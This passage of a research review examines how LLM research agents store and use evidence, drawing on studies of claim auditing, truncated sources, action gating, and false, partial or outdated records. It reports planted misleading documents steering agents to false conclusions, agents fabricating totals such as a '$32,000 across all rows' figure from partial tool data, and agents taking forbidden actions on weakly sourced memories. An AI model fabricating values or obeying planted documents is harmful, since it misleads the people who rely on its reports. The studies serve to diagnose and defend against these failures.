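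A smaller change to the writer's input had a much smaller effect. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes in AI-Q with excerpts from the cited pages, the share of claims that their citations didn't support fell by a factor of only about 1.2. Their fixes raised citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims, by three to seven percentage points. These measures differ from Wu's, so we can't compare the numbers directly, but giving the writer source text seems to be only part of what made ClaimWriter effective.

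The links also make reports easier to update. When Wu changed the sources, ClaimWriter carried the changed facts into the revised report more often than the other update methods, and it cost less.

### Does a claim-based audit favour a claim-based writer?

ClaimWriter assembles a report from short sourced facts, and ClaimProbe evaluates the report by splitting it into claims and looking for them in the sources. Some of the measured improvement could come from this similarity between how the report is written and how it is evaluated.

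A sentence that combines six sources is harder to split into claims and match to evidence than one that closely follows a single extracted fact. For example, "Heat pumps did well in most trials, but mainly in well-insulated homes" might be an excellent summary even though no single passage states it. An auditor that looks for one matching passage could mark it as unsupported, and a writer that avoids such sentences would then get a better score for a less useful report.

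The measure of necessary facts could have a similar bias. If the audit finds those facts in much the same way as the writer extracts its own, both will tend to extract details such as numbers and named findings and miss others, such as a caveat that runs through a whole article.

A report can also mislead even if every claim in it is supported. Suppose three trials find that a treatment works and two find that it doesn't. A report could describe all five accurately but give the two negative trials only half a sentence, and leave readers thinking the question is settled. To address this kind of problem, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) tests instructions that tell an agent to state the conditions behind each finding, report disagreements between sources and avoid conclusive language unless the sources justify it. A claim-by-claim audit has no obvious way to reward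 a writer for following these instructions.

This similarity probably doesn't explain all of Wu's result. An invented statistic has no match in the sources however the auditor splits the sentence, and a reduction by a factor of 2.6 or more is large. Researchers could test how much the similarity explains by giving people the sources and both versions of a report, without saying which writer produced which, and asking whether the conclusions follow. The rubric scores offer some reassurance because they don't depend on splitting the text into claims, but Wu's audit showed that they can miss a lot.

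### The same questions with more and less evidence

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, came closer to the ideal design, but with short answers instead of reports. Each model answered the same questions in four conditions:

- with no evidence
- with the full text
- with passages that a retriever selected from the text
- with only the passages that annotators had marked as necessary, called the oracle evidence

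Xia then calculated how much of the possible benefit from evidence a model obtained:

R = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

Here S_c is the model's score in the condition being tested, such as the full text, S_no is its score with no evidence, and S_oracle is its score with the oracle evidence. Suppose two models both score 0.60 with the full text and 0.80 with the oracle evidence. If the first scores 0.10 with no evidence, the full text adds 0.50 of a possible 0.70, so R is 71%. If the second scores 0.50 with no evidence, the full text adds only 0.10 of a possible 0.30, so R is 33%. The second model relied much more on prior knowledge to reach the same full-text score.

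The study tested five open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and the results depended on the task. In synthetic tests, models benefited less from evidence inside a long text than from the same evidence in compact form. An evidence memory relies on this effect. But on questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, models did better with the full text than with retrieved passages. Stronger retrieval narrowed some of the gaps but didn't change that conclusion.

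This is probably because retrieval missed some of the articles needed to answer the questions, as it might miss Nicole's article in the Cornes example. Compact evidence is better only if the selection is good enough, as in the synthetic tests, where selection was nearly perfect.

R can exceed 100% because the oracle evidence isn't always the best possible input. Annotators may leave out a neighbouring sentence, an alternative name or a repeated fact that helps the model. An evidence memory that stores only the minimum could omit the same kinds of helpful details.

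Xia's scores measure how well an answer matches the reference and how well the model's cited passages match the annotated ones. They don't measure whether each claim follows from the evidence. The inputs were documents, not agent traces, so they contained no failed calls or abandoned plans. None of the conditions added a step to check claims.

The benefit of reading selectively also varies among stronger models. In November, *You don't need long context* (2026) compared models that received the full input with agents that read only the relevant parts and compressed their history as it grew. On LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65.0% with the full input and 84.0% when reading selectively, while GPT-5.6 Sol improved only from 82.0% to 83.0%. This fits the idea that filtering helps less when a model already reads long inputs well. However, the selective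 agents could take several steps, while the full-input models answered directly, so some of Opus's 19-point gain may come from the extra steps.

Long traces seem to affect citations as well as accuracy. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated reports from 14 models and found that deeper searching made their citations less factually accurate, even though the links still worked and led to relevant pages. This is a good reason to try filtering, but it doesn't show that filtering would solve the problem, because a deeper search may also lead an agent to attempt harder claims.

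### How much of each source the writer sees

A filter also determines how much of each kept source the writer sees. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, July 2026) tested this with a research agent small enough to run on a laptop, using Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters.

Chaganti took 63 recent research papers and turned the title and abstract of each into a research question. The correct sources for each question were the papers that the original paper cited, 17.7 on average. The agent wrote a cited brief from either those sources or papers it found through its own search. In both cases Chaganti cut each source's text to a fixed length, from 400 to 1,500 characters.

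The table gives two measures. Faithfulness is the share of cited claims that their sources support. Trustworthy coverage is faithfulness multiplied by the share of the correct papers that the brief cites.

| Characters per source | Faithfulness, retrieved papers | Faithfulness, correct papers | Coverage, retrieved papers | Coverage, correct papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 44.6% | 36.7% | 0.179 | 0.225 |
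| 800 | 55.4% | 51.3% | 0.216 | 0.309 |
| 1,200 | 57.2% | 52.4% | 0.219 | 0.301 |
| 1,500 | 58.1% | 58.0% | 0.222 | 0.328 |

More text clearly improved faithfulness. The briefs also contained more claims as faithfulness rose, so the model wasn't improving its score by writing less. At 1,500 characters, faithfulness was almost the same with retrieved papers as with the correct ones. Chaganti concludes that faithfulness depends on how much of a source the writer sees, while coverage depends on which sources the search finds. The search found fewer than half of the correct papers, and the model couldn't cite the ones it never received, however much text it saw from the others.

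The paper's title states this more strongly, as "exposure bounds faithfulness". But with retrieved papers, increasing the text from 800 to 1,500 characters added less than three points, and about 42% of cited claims still lacked support. At that point, the small model was probably limited more by its ability to use the text than by the amount of text.

The faithfulness score also leaves out most of the writing, because between 51% and 64% of the sentences in the briefs had no citation. The scores came from a small classifier rather than a person, although more text also improved faithfulness when scored with a second classifier from a different family.

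The practical risk for an evidence memory is storing excerpts that are too short. VeriTrace's quotes run from 200 to 500 characters, near the bottom of Chaganti's range. But Chaganti truncated each source, whereas a good filter would select the relevant passage, so a 400-character quote might do much better than these results suggest. The study also can't show where extra text starts to do harm, because eighteen sources of 1,500 characters would already take up most of the model's 8,192-token context window.

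Chaganti also tried repairing shorter briefs after the model had written them, which helps show what effect a claim check has. One method deleted unsupported claims, another rewrote weak ones, and a third attached different citations. All raised faithfulness by similar amounts, but none improved trustworthy coverage, which stayed near 0.19. The repairs removed citations to correct papers along with the bad claims, and this loss roughly cancelled out the gain in faithfulness.

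### Evidence before an action

An agent that issues refunds or changes records needs its evidence before it acts, because checking the final report comes too late. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) studied this with SafeActBench, which has 656 cases from areas including customer service, healthcare and smart-home control.

The benchmark keeps an "Evidence Ledger", which links each established fact to the tool output it came from and to the thing it describes. If an agent must refund charge C2, for example, it has to look up the amount of C2. Finding that charge C1 was for $49.99 doesn't count, even if C2 happens to be for the same amount. An action counts as supported only if the agent established every required fact before taking it:

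Supported(a) ⇔ every r in R(a) is established before a

Here a is the action and R(a) is the set of facts it requires. Ordinary code applies the rule, so the result doesn't depend on a judge model.

The ledger, which resembles an evidence memory, belongs to the evaluator, and the agent never sees it. The benchmark therefore shows where agents act without evidence, but not whether access to a ledger would stop them.

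Agents did much better at judging actions than at gathering the evidence for them. The ten model-harness combinations were right in 78% to 98% of cases when they were given a fixed proposed action and asked whether to allow, block or defer it. They succeeded in only 31% to 61% when they had to investigate and then take a single correct action. The two sets of cases differ and the interactive scoring is stricter, so the gap exaggerates the difference in ability. But Lin and colleagues found that agents usually carried out a single action correctly once they had the required evidence. Many failures came earlier, when an agent stopped investigating too soon or acted before it had finished investigating.

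A ledger the agent could read might help by listing the facts still missing. It would be harder to build than the benchmark's version, because the researchers wrote the required facts for each case in advance, while a working agent would have to decide which facts a refund requires.

Each model in the benchmark also ran both in its own company's harness, or a closely associated one, and in a shared basic harness. This apparently minor change shifted overall success by 2.1 to 5.5 points, and one of the five models did better in the basic harness. An evidence memory is itself a change to the harness, and EvidenceLoop's five-point gain is within this range.

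### Gains that came from something else

In November, a different Lin (2026) audited research on answering questions about long videos, where some systems add transcripts or on-screen text to the model's input. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* changed one part of the system at a time and kept the questions, the number of video frames and the grading the same.

The audit first overturned Lin's own initial result, that choosing frames carefully and adding transcripts improved accuracy by 4.7 points on three sets of 200 questions. Lin found that the system had no stored transcripts for two of the sets, made up of crime and violence videos, and had run on them without adding any text. The apparent gain on these two sets was only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. A working evidence memory could fail in the same way, so a test needs to confirm that the records reach the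 writer.

When Lin added real transcripts, the effect depended on the videos and on where the text went in the prompt:

| Videos | Transcript after the question | Transcript before the question |
|---|---|---|
| Video-MME (long general videos) | Not a clear gain | About 4 points higher |
| XD-Violence (fights and normal scenes) | 10 points lower | No change |
| UCF-Crime (surveillance footage) | 13 points lower | 13 points lower |

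Much of the surveillance footage was silent, and the transcription program had invented speech for it. On the violence videos, moving the same transcripts elsewhere in the prompt removed the harm. If a transcript's position can make a ten-point difference, we can't tell whether the evidence caused the result of an experiment that changes both the evidence and the prompt's layout. Lin had already seen other results when deciding to run the comparison that found the four-point gain, so that gain is less certain than one from a planned test.

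The number of questions was another problem. Careful frame selection plus transcripts appeared to add 6.5 points on 200 questions, but only 1.7 on the full set of 900. Lin calculated that a 200-question test could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 10 points in this setting. EvidenceLoop's gain also came from a 200-question test.

The largest improvement in the audit, 15.1 points of accuracy on questions about musical performances, came from switching to a model that can process sound as well as images. The new model kept 92% of that gain when Lin silenced the soundtrack, so most of it came from having a different model rather than from the sound.

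A researcher could run the same kind of test on an evidence memory that uses a helper model, such as the evidence chain in EChO-Agent. They could have its text model answer directly from the tool reports, or give its audio model a chain from a different clip. If accuracy barely changed, the improvement would have little to do with the evidence.

### What counts as equal computation

It is hard to give an agent with an evidence memory the same budget as one with tools alone. Suppose an agent has read 60 pages of 5,000 tokens each. A writer that reads the whole trace once processes 300,000 tokens. With an evidence memory, extraction processes the same 300,000 tokens, and the writer then reads perhaps 10,000 more in the selected records. For a single answer, the two systems process about the same number of tokens.

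For a report with eight sections, each written in a separate call, the raw-trace writer would process 2.4 million tokens and the memory-based writer about 380,000. An equal budget would leave the memory-based system plenty of computation for checking its claims. EvidenceLoop, by contrast, uses far more computation than the ordinary agent because it runs solvers in parallel. A fair comparison would therefore give results at several budgets and count the extraction and checking calls as well as the writing calls.

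Measuring only accuracy can also hide the effect of an evidence memory. Suppose an ordinary agent and an agent with an evidence memory each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but 55 of the ordinary agent's correct answers follow from the evidence it retrieved, compared with 75 for the agent with the memory. Their accuracy would be the same, although a reader could check 20 more of the second agent's answers against a source. Xia's experiments and Lin's audit would not detect this improvement because they score answers, but Wu and Chaganti could because they compared claims with sources.

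## What happens when the stored evidence is false, partial or out of date?

A support check can't catch an error that was already in the stored record, so an agent that copies a bad source faithfully will pass.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive that held 4,772 documents for 1920. The assistant's search tool fetched at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". The output seems to support the false claim that the archive has exactly 20 documents for that year. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on outputs that left out a search limit, a total or a warning that a value was an estimate. Three verifier models each judged all 30 answers and accepted every one.

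In a separate test, verifiers judged 46 false answers that agents had written themselves. They accepted 96% when asked whether the answer was supported and 98% when asked whether it was correct. They rejected all 46 only when Jeffries both asked about correctness and supplied the missing facts.

Storing a claim can also remove the clues about how far to trust it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built pairs of conversations that contain the same claim from different sources. For example, the user says they live in Seattle in one conversation, and only a third party reports it in the other. The researchers tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the system stored at least some claims from the weaker source as plain facts, preferences or rules. On average, the systems left out 74% of these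 claims, stored 18% without the source's limits, and stored only 8% with them. A later agent that reads "The user lives in Seattle" cannot tell whether the user or a third party said so.

### One false document

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested what research agents do with a credible-looking document that supports a false conclusion. The study ran two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each, and Google's Gemini Deep Research on the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely mentioned it.

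Across the six open-source combinations, one misleading document raised the average failure rate from 0% to 54.7%. Adding more documents raised it only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three. Repetition had a larger effect on Gemini, whose failure rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

The open-source agents failed more often when the misleading material arrived later. The failure rate was 40.5% when it arrived before the research began, 44.2% during the research, and 85.5% just before the final writing. This is probably because later searches can contradict material that arrives early. A memory could weaken this correction by passing an early record to the writer unchanged. WebThinker compresses what it finds into a document memory, and in some runs its report reused misleading evidence from early in the search. Even so, WebThinker failed less often overall (55%) than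 DeerFlow (67%), which passes retrieved documents to the writer more directly.

All three models had classified each of these documents as misleading when they examined it on its own with a search tool. An agent can therefore adopt a conclusion that its own model would reject in a separate check. This result doesn't measure how well models detect false sources in general, because the researchers kept only documents that the models recognised as misleading.

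Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. One was an instruction to corroborate important claims, and the other was a second agent that searched again and revised the finished report claim by claim.

| Defence | Reports endorsing the false conclusion, by model |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37–57% |
| Second agent after the research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

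With one model, Intern-S1-Pro, the two defences together did worse than either alone. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the misleading documents again and accept them.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests a more direct conflict. An agent must piece together the answers to its 100 questions from records such as safety certificates and delivery logs. The researchers then add one document that states a false answer outright. This lowered the accuracy of four strong models by 66 to 88 percentage points. With the false document present, GPT-5.4 still retrieved at least one truthful record in all 100 runs, but it averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and retrieved a complete set of records in only 16 runs instead of 45.

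The paper divides the chance of giving the false answer, d, into two parts:

d = (1 − r) · δ₀ + r · δ₁

Here r is the chance that the agent finds a refutation before it stops searching, δ₀ is the chance that it gives the false answer without one, and δ₁ is the chance that it gives the false answer despite having one. If r is 40%, δ₀ is 95% and δ₁ is 20%, the agent gives the false answer 65% of the time. Storing evidence well might lower δ₁, but only further searching raises r.

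When GPT-5.4 received all the records and the false document at once, without having to search, it gave the false answer to only 8 questions. Most of its errors therefore seem to come from gathering the evidence. But in two of the three failed runs that the researchers read closely, the agent had already retrieved a refutation. A memory that put the conflicting records next to each other might have helped in those two runs.

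### Half of the rows

Partial data can do similar damage even when nothing in the source is false. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent whose tool returned only half of a table's rows. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", but the full table gives $48,750.

The agent added up those rows correctly but was wrong to describe the total as "across all rows". A checker that looks only at the number would miss this mistake. If the agent stored the total with a link to the tool output, a later check could recalculate it from the same rows and get $32,000 again. The sum would even pass a formal proof in EG-VAR, because EG-VAR assumes that its tools work correctly.

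Kaynar and colleagues ran four agents on 30 tasks with nine kinds of tool fault, for 2,100 runs. They counted an answer as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. When a tool returned partial data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. When a tool denied permission, 15.3% did, and the agent usually reported that it had failed.

The figure for partial data may be too low, because in about 100 of the 324 runs the fault never occurred or didn't change the output. If all the fabricated answers came from the other runs, the rate among agents that received damaged data was about 56%.

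The researchers also built a monitor. Once an error has appeared, a stronger model watches the agent and suggests corrections. Before the agent answers, ordinary code checks whether the main values appear in the tool outputs and recalculates simple totals and averages. Across all the faults, the monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. It added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent itself took 11 steps.

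With partial data, the monitor lowered fabrication only to 32.1%. A shortened table produces no error message, so the monitor did not intervene in 224 of the 324 runs. Telling the agent never to invent values didn't help, because the agent failed to detect that anything was missing. Removing written reasoning raised fabrication on partial data from 38% to 52%. The agents used fairly small or older models, and stronger ones may be more likely to detect incomplete data.

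How often agents receive partial data depends on the system. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined one deployed agent in which software cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results (34%) before the model saw them. In *TurnCost* (2026), fewer than 1% of 56,164 outputs to coding agents carried a marker showing that something had been cut.

### Old facts and bad lessons

A stored fact can become false before the agent uses it. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan, who moved from Bora-Hansgrohe to TotalEnergies. The old and new records both name Sagan, so they match the question "Which team does Sagan ride for now?" about equally well. For 468 facts that had changed, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

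Some agents also store lessons from past tasks, and a lesson can already be wrong when it is stored. The agent gets feedback only on whether the whole task succeeded, so it has to guess which of its actions mattered. Lee and colleagues found a stored rule that a household task ends once an object is beside a lit lamp. The run from which the rule was drawn contradicted it, and an agent that followed the rule failed a task it could do without memory.

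They examined 355 such failures across five memory systems, all on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A judge model traced 52% of them to a lesson the agent had followed:

- In 70 cases, the lesson was wrong.
- In 45, the agent misused a valid lesson.
- In 41, the agent applied a valid lesson to the wrong situation.
- In 28, the agent overlooked a better lesson.

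In WikiTrace, the lessons alone raised the average score by 7.5 points over no memory, and adding links to source runs raised it by about three more. The links also made each task 17% more expensive. Wrong or misapplied lessons caused 13 of WikiTrace's failures, half as many as without the links. When the agent opened a source run, it changed its plan because of what it found 43% of the time.

Chance accounts for a lot of the failures that memory appears to cause in a working agent. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it could normally do, which is more than it failed with the lessons, whether or not they were linked.

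A link also can't show that the world has changed since the source run. An agent that rechecked Sagan's old team against the original page would find that the record matched the page, even though it was out of date.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling or weighting sources | False or weak sources | Tests of labels for permission, but not for truth |
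| Completeness fields | Partial data | Good results in tool outputs, but no test in stored records |
| Expiry dates | Facts that change without the agent noticing | No direct test in these studies |
| Keeping conflicting records side by side | False or outdated records | Good results when the records have dates or the evidence is complete |

Zhan and colleagues tested source labels by giving seven models a stored claim and a later task that depended on it. When the memory didn't indicate the claim's source, the models took a forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the matching permitted action in 49.4%, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Describing the source in the memory's text lowered forbidden actions only to 40.5%. Adding a structured label lowered them to 2.7%, while permitted actions stayed at 53.9%. In a complete system where a model assigned the labels, forbidden actions fell from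 59 of 350 cases to none.

These labels record what a source may authorise. Weighting sources by how likely they are to be right is harder, because a false document can look authoritative. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, documents that appeared to come from prestigious institutions misled the open-source agents more often than those that appeared to come from obscure ones (61.0% against 46.2%). An agent that gave more weight to prestige could do worse. A useful weight would have to be based on independent evidence of the source's track record.

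Completeness fields have stronger support. When Jeffries changed the archive's output to "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents", with a note that the list wasn't complete, agents stopped making false claims about totals, which had appeared in 62% of answers. After similar changes to the other outputs, the verifiers went from accepting the false answers all 90 times to rejecting them all 90 times. The new wording also included instructions to the agent, so the added facts may not explain the whole effect on what agents wrote. Labels did little to stop agents from confusing two kinds of ID number, which they still did in 94% of answers.

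Telling the agent what to do about a gap also seems to help. In *TurnCost*, coding agents narrowed their next query 76.9% of the time when a truncated output came with advice, and 44.0% of the time when it came with only a marker. Only 50 cases lacked advice, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a fuller record for cases where an agent lacks permission to see some documents, listing what is missing and which claims the gap affects. The main comparison uses scripts programmed to report gaps or ignore them, so it doesn't show how well real agents would report them. Any such record also depends on a tool that can detect the gap, and the tool behind the $32,000 answer gave no warning.

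Murshed ran the best test of keeping conflicting records together, comparing two memories that ranked the same current record first for every question. One also returned the outdated versions, while the other had overwritten them. The table shows how often each model then gave the current answer.

| Memory | Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | Qwen2.5-14B, dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | GLM-4.6, dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
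| Keeps old versions | 32.7% | 98.3% | 68.4% | 95.7% |
| Overwrites old versions | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.2% |

Old versions of facts did great harm when they were shown without dates, but adding the dates removed almost all of it. Showing the date is therefore an easy alternative to deletion, provided that the date is right. Deletion can remove the wrong facts. In one system that used a model to edit its store, the smaller of two models deleted facts about unrelated people, and for 13.3% of facts the search no longer returned any version.

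A memory system can also keep old records and mark them as invalid, but its search then has to take the marks into account. Graphiti, a memory system already in use, marked most outdated records correctly, but its default search ignored the marks. Putting valid records first raised the share of correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3% on a sample of 150 facts. *PACMI* (2026) also invalidates any memory that depends on a replaced record. It starts from a graph whose links are already labelled, but a working agent would have to build that graph itself.

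All of these methods work only if the newer fact reaches the store. When it doesn't, an expiry date could help by prompting the agent to search again after a set time. That time is hard to choose, since one cyclist may change teams after a year and another may stay for ten. The agent wastes searches on facts that are still true if the date is too early, and repeats an outdated answer with a valid citation if it is too late.
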